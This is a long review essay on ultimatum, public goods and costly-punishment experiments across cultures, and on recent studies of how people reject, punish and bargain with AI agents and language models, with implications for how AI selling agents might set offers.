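In the pooled data, proposers offered similar shares in every region. Responders in Asia rejected offers more often than those in the United States, and Americans in the east rejected them more often than those in the west. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no link between such differences and national scores for individualism, trust, competitiveness or income inequality. Only respect for authority had predictive value, with lower offers in countries where people respect it more. Many studies sampled a single city, and two that compared the United States with Japan differed on which country's proposers offered more. A person's nationality is therefore a poor predictor of what they will accept.

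Most of these subjects were university students. Joseph Henrich (2000) had the Machiguenga, who live in the Peruvian Amazon, play the game and compared them with a group in Los Angeles. The Machiguenga offered 26 percent of the money on average and almost never refused an offer. Henrich and colleagues then extended the work to 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from about a quarter to more than half. People offered more in societies that relied more on market exchange.

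The highest average offers came from Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose people hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by elaborate rules. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders sometimes refused offers of more than half. The researchers connected this to local customs in which accepting a large gift obligates the recipient to the giver. Responders elsewhere occasionally refuse such offers too.

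In a later project, Henrich and colleagues (2006) studied costly punishment in 15 societies, using ultimatum and third-party punishment games. Some people in every society paid to punish unequal splits, and they did so more often as the splits became more unequal. The amount of punishment varied widely between societies, and those that punished more also gave more in the dictator game.

### Paying to punish in groups

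Fehr and Gächter ran their public goods game with and without the punishment stage. When groups changed every round, players contributed about 19 percent of their tokens without punishment and 58 percent with it. When groups stayed together, the figures were about 38 and 85 percent. Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds, and many players were giving nothing by the end.

The same economists published a second version in 2002, in which no two players met twice and each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. Over six rounds, 84 percent of players punished at least once. If the people they punished behaved better afterwards, only those people's future partners could benefit.

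Punishment destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the target, so a group can contribute more without ending up richer. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the short games, the losses from punishment outweighed the gains from cooperation. In the long ones, players needed to punish less as time went on, and groups with punishment earned more than groups without it. Punishment also works less well when its targets can punish back. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) allowed this, many people stopped punishing free riders, so cooperation fell.

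Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) had students in 16 cities play the game with punishment. The rules were the same everywhere, but average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Players in every city punished free riders to some extent. The cities differed most in antisocial punishment, which the study defined as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

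In Boston, Nottingham and Copenhagen, players rarely punished generous contributors. In Muscat and Athens, they punished them about as readily as they punished free riders, and punishment did little to raise contributions. Some of this antisocial punishment looked like revenge, since people who had lost tokens in one round tended to punish cooperators in the next. It was also more common where surveys showed weaker disapproval of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. The samples were students from single cities, so they are weak evidence about whole countries. But the results do make it unsafe to assume that a group with the power to punish will use it for the common good.

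### Deterrence, revenge or dislike of being behind

Most punishment experiments can't distinguish between motives for punishing. A free rider has broken a norm, harmed the others and ended up richer than they are, and any of these could motivate a fine that takes three tokens from the free rider for every one the punisher spends. Studies have reached opposite conclusions even when they share authors. Nichola Raihani and Katherine McAuliffe argued in 2012 that people punish because they dislike inequity, not to take revenge for a harm. In 2021, with two colleagues, they reported that revenge was a strong motive and dislike of inequity a weak one.

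In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) tried to separate the motives by having 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games online. In each game, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing, and the participant chose in advance whether to punish in each case. Punishing usually cost 10 pence and took 30 from the target.

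The games differed in one feature at a time. In one, the participant started with 70 pence and the other player with 10, so a thief still ended up behind, with 30 pence to the participant's 50. In another, the other player started with 50, so a theft put the thief ahead by 70 to 50. In other games, a computer decided whether the theft happened, the victim was someone else, or spending 10 pence on punishment took only 10 from the other player. Each motive predicts a different pattern over the twelve decisions. For example, a person who wants to deter theft should spare someone when the computer chose the theft, while a person who only dislikes being behind should punish only when the thief ends up richer.

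| Motive | Whom the person would punish | People who fit the pattern exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 873 |
| Make payoffs equal | Thieves, when punishing narrows the gaps between players | 136 |
| Avoid being behind | Only a thief who ends up richer than they are | 129 |
| Enforce a norm | Anyone who chose to steal, whoever the victim was | 24 |
| Deter | Anyone who chose to steal from them | 15 |
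| Take revenge | Anyone who gained by a theft from them, even one the computer chose | 11 |
| Improve their relative position | Anyone, whenever punishing costs the target more | 4 |
| Get ahead | A thief who has drawn level with them | 2 |
| Antisocial | Only players who did not steal | 0 |
| No exact match | – | 816 |

Among the 321 people who punished and fitted a pattern exactly, 265 were reacting to unequal payoffs. This favours models like Fehr and Schmidt's over models based on intentions, but two fifths of participants fitted no pattern, which weakens the evidence. Equalising payoffs still ranked first among the motives for punishing in a statistical model that allowed for occasional slips, though norm enforcement had more weight than in the exact counts. Many people also punished only the theft from a third party, which none of the listed motives predicts. That game produced the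 largest gap between players, so either sympathy for the victim or dislike of inequality could explain their choice.

Nobody in these games met the same player again, so punishing could not protect anyone from a repeat offence. People who punish to deter may have seen no point in it. But Claessens and colleagues cite experiments in which people punished in the last round of a repeated game, or when the target would never find out, so deterrence can't have been their only motive.

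The large number who never punished is harder to reconcile with Fehr and Gächter's 84 percent. The earlier subjects played in a laboratory, repeatedly lost money to free riders and had several people to punish each round. The online players played for pence, and 38 percent of them did not believe their choices affected anyone's real earnings. Claessens and colleagues suggest that people may also avoid punishing because it can harm their reputation or provoke retaliation, and may carry the habit into anonymous games where neither can happen.

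Age and gender did not predict what kind of punisher someone was. People who cared more about others' payoffs were more likely never to punish, and those who did punish were more often trying to equalise payoffs.

These motives call for different responses from an agent that has caused offence. Someone who punishes because they are behind will probably stop once the gap closes, whereas someone who wants to deter needs a reason to expect better behaviour next time. The person being punished has to guess the motive. According to Claessens and colleagues, a target who sees a fine as the punisher's attempt to get ahead may retaliate instead of cooperating, which could help explain why punishment often fails to improve people's behaviour.

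### Is paid punishment rare outside the laboratory?

In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people pay to punish in experiments but denied that this explains how cooperation survives outside them. He reviewed the anthropological evidence and found few cases in small societies of individuals punishing a free rider at significant loss to themselves. People there mostly gossip, ridicule, avoid the offender or leave, and whoever does so loses little. When they impose something harsher, they usually agree on it first, so that no one person bears the burden or the risk of revenge. Players in a laboratory game don't have these options and can only punish by deducting money.

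One reply is that effective threats are rarely carried out. If potential free riders expect punishment, they contribute, and an observer sees cooperation with hardly any punishment, as in the long games that Gächter, Renner and Sefton ran. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because rare punishment could mean either that the threat works or that there is no threat.

Direct observation provides better evidence. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) found that the Turkana's sanctions for deserting a raid go well beyond gossip and include beatings and fines. But the community reaches a judgment before anyone punishes the deserter, which fits Guala's account of coordinated punishment better than the case of a stranger paying to punish alone.

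Loukas Balafoutas, Nikos Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach (2014) had actors drop litter in public places in Germany to see how strangers would respond. Some bystanders rebuked the offender. Others declined to help when the offender later needed it, and direct rebukes became less common when people could withhold help instead. Individuals therefore do use costly punishment outside the laboratory, but they seem to prefer methods that require less of them.

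Guala's objection applies less to refusing an offer. A buyer who walks away from a bad price doesn't need the power to fine anyone, and often loses little because another seller is nearby. An agent dealing with the public should expect lost sales and complaints much more often than people spending money purely to hurt its principal.

### What an agent can learn from a refusal or a fine

No single share separates the offers people accept from those they refuse. Even within one country, the proposer's best offer changes with the sum being divided, as Slonim and Roth's data show. When offered 40 to 44.5 percent, responders refused 24 percent of the time at the smallest sum, 12.5 percent at the middle one and 5 percent at the largest. For offers of 45 to 49.5 percent, the refusal rates were about 10, 5 and 0 percent. The table uses these rates to estimate what a proposer keeps on average out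 of 100, taking the lowest offer in each range.

| Offer | Sum worth 2.5 hours' wages | Sum worth 12.5 hours' wages | Sum worth 62.5 hours' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| 45 | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| 50 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Offering 40 instead of 45 loses the proposer about four points when the sum is smallest but gains two when it is largest. An agent that learned from small sales that people punish anything under 45 would therefore be slightly too generous in large ones, and an agent trained on large sales would lose many small deals. Neighbouring offers earn similar amounts, so a principal who values a reliable agreement gives up little by offering 45 in every sale.

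A refusal isn't enough to infer the responder's minimum either. One person may refuse 40 because they think half is fair, and another because they believe they earned more than half. A third, in a society like the Au's, might refuse 60 because they don't want the obligation that comes with accepting it. A higher offer would help with the first two but make things worse with the third.

Fines are even harder to interpret. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, only about three quarters of punishments were imposed by above-average contributors on below-average ones. In the cities with the most antisocial punishment, a fine was much weaker evidence that its target had given too little. An agent that contributed more after every fine might draw more fines from people who resent generous players. It can check what the others contributed before deciding that it was at fault.

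## Whether people reject and punish machines as they do people

Nearly all the offers and thefts in those experiments came from other people. How an AI agent should act also depends on whether people hold machines to the same standard, and for about two decades the evidence suggested that they are more lenient with machines.

### The older finding

In the 1995 experiment mentioned earlier, Sally Blount asked people for the smallest share of 10 dollars they would accept. The average was about 2.90 dollars when the other player chose the split, about 2.10 when a neutral third person did, and about 1.20 when a random device did. Another player received the rest in all three cases, so the differences came from who or what chose the split. The neutral person is the closest of the three to an AI agent because neither keeps the money, though an agent usually works for somebody who does.

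Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had 19 people respond to proposed splits of 10 dollars while lying in a brain scanner. Some offers supposedly came from people and others from a computer. The subjects refused offers of 1 or 2 dollars less often when the computer made them. The researchers suggested that a low offer from a computer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions.

Other researchers came to treat the result as settled. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game*, a paper on whether the game can measure irritability and anger, states that responders frequently refuse low offers only when they believe they are playing against a human.

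In some experiments of this kind, however, refusing a computer's offer can't hurt anyone else. *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan* describes a typical procedure. Participants are offered 5 to 50 percent of 16 or 32 dollars. They learn that strangers' offers are real choices from past games, whereas an algorithm sets the computer's offers and its winnings go back to the laboratory. Someone who refuses 80 cents from the computer therefore loses that money, and the laboratory presumably keeps 16 dollars instead of 15.20. Most models of fairness imply that people should accept, since nobody meant to be unfair and no other player ends up ahead. The low refusal rate in such a game is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat an agent that sells things for an owner.

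### When a language model makes the offer

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), the machine acted for a person, who received whatever it earned. In the main experiment, 2,905 online participants played five two-player games. One player in each interaction had the support of ChatGPT, using decisions the researchers had collected from an early 2023 version. Depending on the treatment, ChatGPT took over at random or the player chose whether to delegate to it.

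In the ultimatum game, participants who knew whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding set a minimum acceptable offer that averaged 4.17 out of 10 units for ChatGPT and 4.12 for a person. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. It would be the same if one participant in twenty asked ChatGPT for one unit more than they asked of a person, and everyone else asked both for the same amount. If these stricter participants all raised their minimum from 4 to 5, a proposer who offered 4 would lose another 5 percent of deals, worth 0.3 units on average. The result is good evidence that these participants were not more lenient toward ChatGPT, but it does little to show that people are harsher on a language model.

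The same people offered less when ChatGPT was the responder, 4.53 units compared with 4.81 for a person. They said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other player. They may also have expected ChatGPT to settle for less, and it did accept lower offers than people did. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, people seemed to mind getting less than a machine as much as getting less than a person, but they seemed less bothered by getting more than a machine.

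Participants who did not know whether the other player had delegated to an agent behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected many players to delegate. Someone who delegates could therefore get slightly better offers by hiding the agent, and participants seem to have anticipated this. They delegated 41 percent of decisions when nobody would know and 38 percent when the other side would be told.

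Borthakur, Diep and Plaks reported a clearer difference in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (2025), where people played 21 rounds of the ultimatum game with either an AI or a human counterpart. Participants refused unfair offers more often when the AI made them, and reported more negative emotions afterwards. They were also less likely to refuse an AI's offer when it favoured them. Because the game was repeated, these results may partly reflect participants refusing offers to get better ones in later rounds.

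### What people think a machine may do

We can't tell from behaviour alone which rule people think applies to a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured this directly with a method that Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed. Participants read about an action and rate how socially appropriate it is. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one among people who read the same description. The bonus pays them to report what they believe others think, which is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

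In the first experiment, run in September 2025, a representative sample of 1,153 British people rated all eleven ways of splitting 10 pounds in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half read that a person made the split, and half that the person had delegated it to a language model. In the second, a month later, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They read about a human responding to a human, a human responding to a language model, or a language model responding to a human.

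The researchers scored the four possible ratings from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), so neighbouring ratings are 0.67 apart. The table shows the change in the average rating when a language model replaced one of the people.

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Model makes this split in the dictator game | Person rejects this offer from a model | Model rejects this offer from a person |
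|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

In the dictator game, people rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice for both humans and models. But they rated every split that gave the recipient 7 pounds or less as less appropriate when a model made it. The effect was stronger for selfish splits than for generous ones, and Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people object to ungenerous machines. However, the rating for the equal split, which is not ungenerous, fell almost as much as the rating for a 4-pound offer. Some of the drop therefore probably reflects disapproval of letting a machine make the decision at all. In the same sample, 63 percent rated their trust in AI at 1 or 2 on a five-point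 scale.

In the ultimatum game, people thought it more appropriate overall to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was reliable only for offers of more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the strongest effect for low offers, where they found no clear difference. They suggest that people disapprove of an unfair machine but don't want to punish the person who delegated to it.

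The result for hyper-fair offers also surprised them. They interpret an offer of 8 pounds as unfair to the model's own principal, who would get only 2. But rejecting the offer doesn't help the principal, who then loses the 2 pounds too. Raters may instead have taken such an offer for a malfunction that nobody should profit from. Either way, an agent can't count on extra goodwill by offering more than half. The finding also goes against that of Borthakur and colleagues, whose participants were more willing to accept generous offers from an AI. Both could be right, since people often take money they think they ought to refuse.

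When the model rejected an offer, the ratings did not differ reliably from those for a human. So an agent that turns down a bad offer for its principal doesn't seem to break any norm that only people may refuse offers. Dvorak and colleagues' participants offered ChatGPT less than they offered people. If they did so because they expected a machine to accept anything, an agent known to refuse could correct that expectation, and the people it refused would probably not think it had overstepped.

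### Paying to hurt a machine

A responder who refuses an offer also avoids accepting a bad deal. Spending money solely to reduce a machine's payoff is harder to explain, because the machine can't spend the money or feel its loss.

People punish unfair machines as well as unfair people. Eng and Yam (2026) compared the two in a series of experiments, published as *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. More than 6,000 people took part, according to Dolan (2026) in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*. Participants became about as angry at an unfair algorithm as at an unfair person and gave up their own money to retaliate just as often.

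People may find punishing a machine less satisfying than punishing a person. Psychologists distinguish two things that people look for in a mind: agency (the ability to plan and act on purpose) and experience (the ability to feel pain, pleasure or fear). People may think a machine has enough agency to do wrong but too little experience to suffer for it. In Eng and Yam's first main study, participants felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a person. The next two studies repeated only some of the first study's findings, so the gap in satisfaction is less certain than the willingness to punish.

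A further study tested two reasons why punishing a machine might disappoint people, who may want the offender to understand their message or to suffer in retribution. Participants felt more strongly that justice had been done when the machine responded by sounding hurt or by promising fairer offers. A hurt reply seems to satisfy the wish for retribution, and a promise the wish to be understood. The promise is more practical for an agent that acts for someone, because the person can check it against the next offer. A hurt reply also raises the question of whether an agent may express hurt that it might not feel.

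How a machine presents itself can also affect whether people punish it. Yam (2022) studied robot supervisors that gave people negative feedback. People saw more agency in a humanlike robot than in a plainer one, so they were more likely to feel abused by it and to retaliate by switching it off. Observers who only watched the feedback reacted similarly. A seller who gives an agent a name and a personality to make it pleasant may therefore make its bad offers more offensive.

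Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, found that people reacted differently to robots online and in person, which is a reason for caution about all this evidence. They showed people a robot that admitted to doing wrong, and varied whether it seemed emotional. In two online studies with video, people were willing to punish robots, apparently more because the robots seemed to lack feelings than because they seemed to act on purpose. In a third study, people met the robot in a laboratory and wanted neither to blame nor to punish it. Dvorak and colleagues, and Niszczota and Antoniou, also recruited online. Online studies are a fair model of buying from a shop's chat window, but a less good one of dealing with a machine in the same room.

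If people are dissatisfied after punishing a machine, they may look for someone else to punish. Ungless (2025) raises this possibility for serious harms and calls it a "satisfaction gap". The law could punish the AI system or a human who stands in for it, and either might leave victims and the public feeling that justice had not been done. The stakes are much smaller in ordinary trade, where the obvious stand-in is the principal. A buyer who gets no satisfaction from refusing an agent's offer can still leave a bad review of the shop that runs the agent.

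People who only hear about an injustice react differently from those who suffer it. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which observers were less outraged when an AI refused loans to minority applicants than when a person did. They were even more forgiving after reading how the algorithm had learned its bias from past data. Unlike the people in Eng and Yam's experiments, these observers had lost nothing and had no money to spend on punishment. A principal who judges an agent's conduct by the public reaction could therefore underestimate how angry the agent's counterparties are.

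### What unfair machines do to later behaviour

An unfair allocation by a machine may also affect people who never deal with that machine. Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced indifference*, tested this with two games. Participants first received an unfair allocation from either an AI or a person, and could do nothing about it. They then divided resources in an unrelated game that included a selfish human player. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish that player, or keep more and let the player profit.

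| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in the first game | 499 | 12% | 19% |
| A year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 78% | 88% |
| A year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74% | 84% |
| Time in the first game, real stakes in the second | 1,004 | 64% | 77% |

Participants who had dealt with the AI punished less in all four experiments. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people blaming the AI less than they blamed a person for the same allocation. Those who assigned less blame had less desire to punish wrongdoing afterwards.

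A change in design explains the jump in punishment after the first experiment. From the second experiment on, the researchers added a third player who had behaved fairly, and the option that punished the selfish player also rewarded the fair one. Many people may have chosen it mainly to help the fair player. The lower rates of punishment after an unfair AI could therefore reflect less interest in rewarding good behaviour as well as less interest in punishing bad behaviour.

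The name "indifference" also implies that the AI made people less willing to punish. But everyone in the comparison had been treated unfairly, and those treated unfairly by a person may have become angrier and more willing to punish than usual. An experiment would need a third group, treated fairly or not at all, to separate these explanations. Under either one, people would punish human wrongdoers less if unfair machines replaced unfair people.

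An agent's harsh offers may do harm that its principal doesn't bear. If a seller's agent makes such offers and customers grudgingly accept them, the seller keeps the profit, while the customers may become less willing to stand up to someone who cheats a third party.

### Refusing in order to train

Some people refuse low offers because they hope to change what machines offer in future. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool (2024) ran five experiments in which people responded to splits proposed by other participants or by an AI. People who were told that their choices would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than those who were not told this, even when they would never face the AI they were training.

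Refusing unfair offers while an AI learns from the refusals is costly punishment with a purpose that older theories hardly considered. It could improve the offers that thousands of people receive later, whereas refusing one stranger's offer teaches at most that stranger, so the same small sacrifice could have a much larger effect. People did this without any prospect of benefiting themselves, so they were giving up money to support a norm, much as an observer does in third-party punishment.

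The change also lasted into a later session, when participants learned that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained it earlier still rejected more unfair offers than the others. Treiman and colleagues suggest that refusing had become a habit.

An agent that learns from customers' refusals should therefore consider whether the customers believed they were training it. Suppose people would normally accept 35 out of 100 but refuse anything below 45 when they know they are training the system. An agent trained on those refusals will offer about 45. At first, its principal may give up as much as 10 points more per deal than people would normally require. But if refusing low offers becomes a habit, 45 may be the right offer, so the agent can't simply treat the higher refusal rate as an error to correct for.

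### Why the results differ

The old and new experiments differ most obviously in who receives the machine's share. Refusing a computer's offer in the scanner experiments took money from nobody, but refusing ChatGPT's offer in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment left another participant without money. If people refuse because they dislike having less than someone else, they should refuse more in the newer experiment. The high minimum that participants asked for there fits this explanation.

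Other evidence complicates this explanation. Blount's random device also left the larger share to a real person, yet people still accepted lower offers from it than from a human proposer. In another experiment with ChatGPT, responders became more willing to accept its unfair offers when its earnings might go to another person. A human recipient seems to give people a reason to refuse, because someone else will end up with more than they do, and a reason to accept, because refusing hurts someone who may not have chosen the split.

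It should then matter whether the recipient chose to use the machine. Dvorak and colleagues compared players who chose to delegate with players whose decisions ChatGPT took over at random. They combined behaviour in all five games into an index of how far people's choices raised payoffs. When players could choose whether to delegate, the index was 0.63 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards people who decided for themselves. When chance decided, it was 0.65 and 0.69. The gap was twice as large when players could choose, but half of the difference came from better treatment of those who had declined to delegate. A separate measure of prosocial behaviour towards ChatGPT did not differ reliably between the two conditions. People don't appear to treat others much worse for choosing to delegate, at least when the stakes are small.

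Familiarity with chatbots seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues found a gap of about 10 percentage points both before and after ChatGPT's release, and in Dvorak and colleagues' data, people who had already used ChatGPT reacted to it no better than those who hadn't. The year of Sanfey's study could still matter, because people may think of such programs differently now than they did in 2003, when a computer could not hold a conversation. Testing this would require repeating Sanfey's experiment with a language model in place of the computer and changing nothing else.

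An agent can choose its offer without waiting for that test. The earlier calculation, which assumed that people are half as sensitive to inequality when a machine makes the offer, put the best offer at a quarter of the surplus. But given the average and spread of the minimums that Dvorak and colleagues' participants named for ChatGPT, fewer than half of them can have been willing to accept 2.5 out of 10, so a proposer who offered that would have kept less than 36 percent of the surplus on average. People set stricter limits when they name a minimum in advance than when they see a real offer, so the true loss may be smaller. Even so, an agent that represents a person should start from the offers that people accept from one another, and go lower only if it has evidence from its own market that people will accept less.

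## Live bargaining with AI agents: earnings, delays and agreements

In most of the experiments so far, a single refusal ended the bargaining. Someone haggling with a shop's chatbot can usually make a counteroffer after refusing, so they may lose time and part of the surplus, but not necessarily the whole deal.

### Haggling with GPT in Osaka

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied this kind of bargaining with 78 people in a laboratory at the University of Osaka. In each of ten rounds, two players had up to three chances to divide 100 points. The opener proposed a split, the responder could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the opener could refuse that and make a final offer. If the responder refused the final offer, both got nothing. Each delay cut the opener's points to 60 percent of their previous value and the responder's to 40 percent.

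Purely self-interested players would settle at once, with 16 points for the responder, but almost nobody offered so little. If bargaining reached the last offer, the opener would take all 100 points, which would be worth only 36 after two delays. One stage earlier, the responder would therefore have to offer the opener 60, which is also worth 36 after one delay. That would leave the responder 40, worth 16 after one delay, so the opener can begin by offering 16.

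A third of the participants bargained with one another. Another third faced OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not affect anyone's pay. The rest also faced GPT-5.4, but its points could benefit a person. Half the time, a participant's pay depended on what a GPT agent had earned against someone else rather than on their own earnings.

| | Another person | GPT, no beneficiary | GPT, possible human beneficiary |
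|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below half that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Rounds settled on the opening offer | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Rounds that ended with no agreement | 8% | 2% | 0% |

People offered GPT about 3.5 points less than they offered one another. When GPT had no beneficiary, 9 of 130 opening offers to it were even splits, compared with 27 of 130 opening offers to other people.

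Overall, people refused low offers from GPT about as often as low offers from a person. GPT nearly always opened by offering 40 points, and responders could not gain by refusing, because even all 100 points at the next stage would have been worth only 40 to them. Some early refusals may have been failed attempts at haggling, since nearly everyone accepted GPT's offers in the later rounds. In the last five rounds, people were more willing to accept a low offer from GPT than from a person, even when nobody benefited from GPT's points. This fits the older finding that people are lenient towards computers whose winnings go to no one.

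Bargaining between two people was much more likely to fail after a refusal than bargaining with GPT. People refused 15 opening offers from one another, and 11 of those refusals led to no agreement. With GPT, refusals by either side led to no agreement in 5 of 38 cases without a beneficiary and in none of 24 with one. GPT's counteroffers probably helped. After refusing an offer, it proposed an average of 58 or 59 points for the other player, close to the 60 that a self-interested opener would need. People who refused one another's offers proposed only 27. An agent can therefore still reach many agreements after a refusal if it works out what the other side could still gain by waiting.

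The human beneficiary made people more willing to accept GPT's unfair offers. They refused 18 of 129 without a beneficiary and 3 of 126 with one, and they reached agreement earlier when there was a beneficiary. The participants apparently cared more about not hurting a bystander than about earning less than one. In an earlier one-shot experiment by A. I. Ozkes and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues cite, people were also more willing to give up a higher payoff when a person benefited from an algorithm's earnings.

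The size of the effect is uncertain. Each condition had only 26 people, who each answered about five opening offers, so a few stubborn participants could account for most of the 18 refusals. Participants also had to infer from the rule for their own pay that GPT's points might go to another participant, and many later said the rule had not strongly affected their decisions.

### People who only looked like AI

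An agent may also earn less simply because others know it is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated this effect in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* with an experiment in which people made every decision. They recruited 2,234 people online in the United States and put them in groups of three, where each player saw the other two labelled as Human or AI. Nobody knew their own label, so players labelled AI had no reason to bargain differently.

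In each of ten rounds, the players in a group divided 12 points by moving around a grid of possible splits. Any two players could settle the round by staying on the same split for ten seconds, and a player who did not join them got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned 72.5 pence per round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labelled Human. Delay doesn't explain the gap, because a point was worth about 21 pence at the time of agreement for both kinds of player.

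Some of the gap came from exclusion, since players labelled AI joined the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for the others. But joining as many agreements as the others, on the terms they actually received, would have recovered only about 4 of the missing 15 pence. Most of the loss came from smaller shares, even in agreements that all three players accepted. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, A. Baranski and colleagues found that women earned less than men mainly because others excluded them. A principal who checks only how many deals an agent closes would miss most of a loss like the one Godazgar's team found.

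The difference was already present in the opening offers. Among players who faced one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI, those labelled Human offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. Those labelled AI, who didn't know their own label, made similar offers of 3.23 and 2.58.

The gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. But the players labelled AI were people, so the others had no chance to discover that an AI might be a better partner. Y. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who could choose their partners learned to prefer trustworthy AI to humans. A reliable agent may therefore lose less to the label over time than these players did.

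Describing the AI as a person's delegate did little to close the earnings gap. Half the groups were told that some players might be AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to one. Players labelled AI earned 16.0 pence less per round than the others when described as independent agents, and 14.8 pence less when described as delegates. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that delegation halved the gap, but there is no evidence of a reduction that large.

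The stakes were small, with a bonus of at most £3.06. Nearly a third of the people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, and Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether players dropped out more often under one label than the other. We also can't tell from the labels what a real agent would earn, because a player who didn't know that others saw them as an AI couldn't respond to the lower offers. A real agent could hold out for more, offer better terms or explain whom it represents.

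Other researchers have done the reverse and hidden a real AI. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests predictions of human decisions using data from people who bargained against language models with names such as "Alice" and did not know they were dealing with a machine. Running the same bargaining with and without disclosure would show how much of an agent's result comes from its conduct and how much from people knowing it is an AI.

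### Why a human beneficiary helped only in Osaka

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether an AI does better when it might be acting for a person. In Osaka, people almost stopped refusing GPT's offers when someone else might receive its points. In the American groups, players labelled AI did about as badly when others thought they represented a person as when others did not.

The two experiments disagree much less when one compares the same behaviour in each. In Osaka, giving GPT a human beneficiary affected how people answered its offers but had almost no effect on what they offered it. Earnings in the American groups depended heavily on what players proposed, so both experiments suggest that people don't offer an AI much more when a person will benefit.

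The two games also gave people different ways to refuse an offer. In Osaka, refusing GPT's offer put the beneficiary's money at risk along with the responder's own. In a group of three, a player could leave out the AI and settle with the third player, so the surplus went to someone else instead of disappearing. Similarly, a shopper who leaves one seller's agent for a rival seller has little reason to feel that they have wasted anyone's money.

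The person behind the AI may also have seemed more deserving in one experiment than in the other. The Osaka beneficiary was a participant who had not chosen to use GPT, while the imaginary principal in the American groups had handed their decisions to a machine. This probably explains little, since the earlier evidence suggests that people hold delegation against others only slightly. Using the Osaka payment rule in groups of three would test whether people still sympathize with the beneficiary when they have someone else to deal with.

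Until then, an agent that sells for someone shouldn't expect better offers just because it mentions its principal. Doing so could reduce refusals, but a seller who set the price gets less sympathy than a bystander.

### Fair trades and profitable ones

An agent's earnings also depend on its strategy. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared the strategies of 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program in a trading game. Each of three players started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. Players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for another, and each kept the increase in the value of their chips.

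The program was a Bayesian agent, meaning it assigned probabilities to the other players' possible values and revised them after each acceptance or refusal. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table shows how much each kind of group gained, as a share of the most it could have gained without leaving anyone worse off.

| Players in the group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
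|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. It also tended to trade chips away early and then lack them when a better trade came up. Both language models date from 2024, so their generosity is weak evidence about current agents.

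Qian and colleagues interpret the people's even swaps as a fairness norm. Some participants said they wanted to be fair, but twice as many described trying to maximise their profit as described a collaborative strategy. An even swap is also easy to work out, and it need not divide the gains equally. Suppose one player swaps five blue chips, worth 20 cents each to them, for five red ones, worth 90 cents each, and so gains $3.50. If the other player values blue at 60 cents and red at 50, they gain only 50 cents. But because the values are private, the number of chips is the only measure of fairness that both players can check. An agent dealing with people may therefore need to offer terms that look fair, even when it has estimated the true gains.

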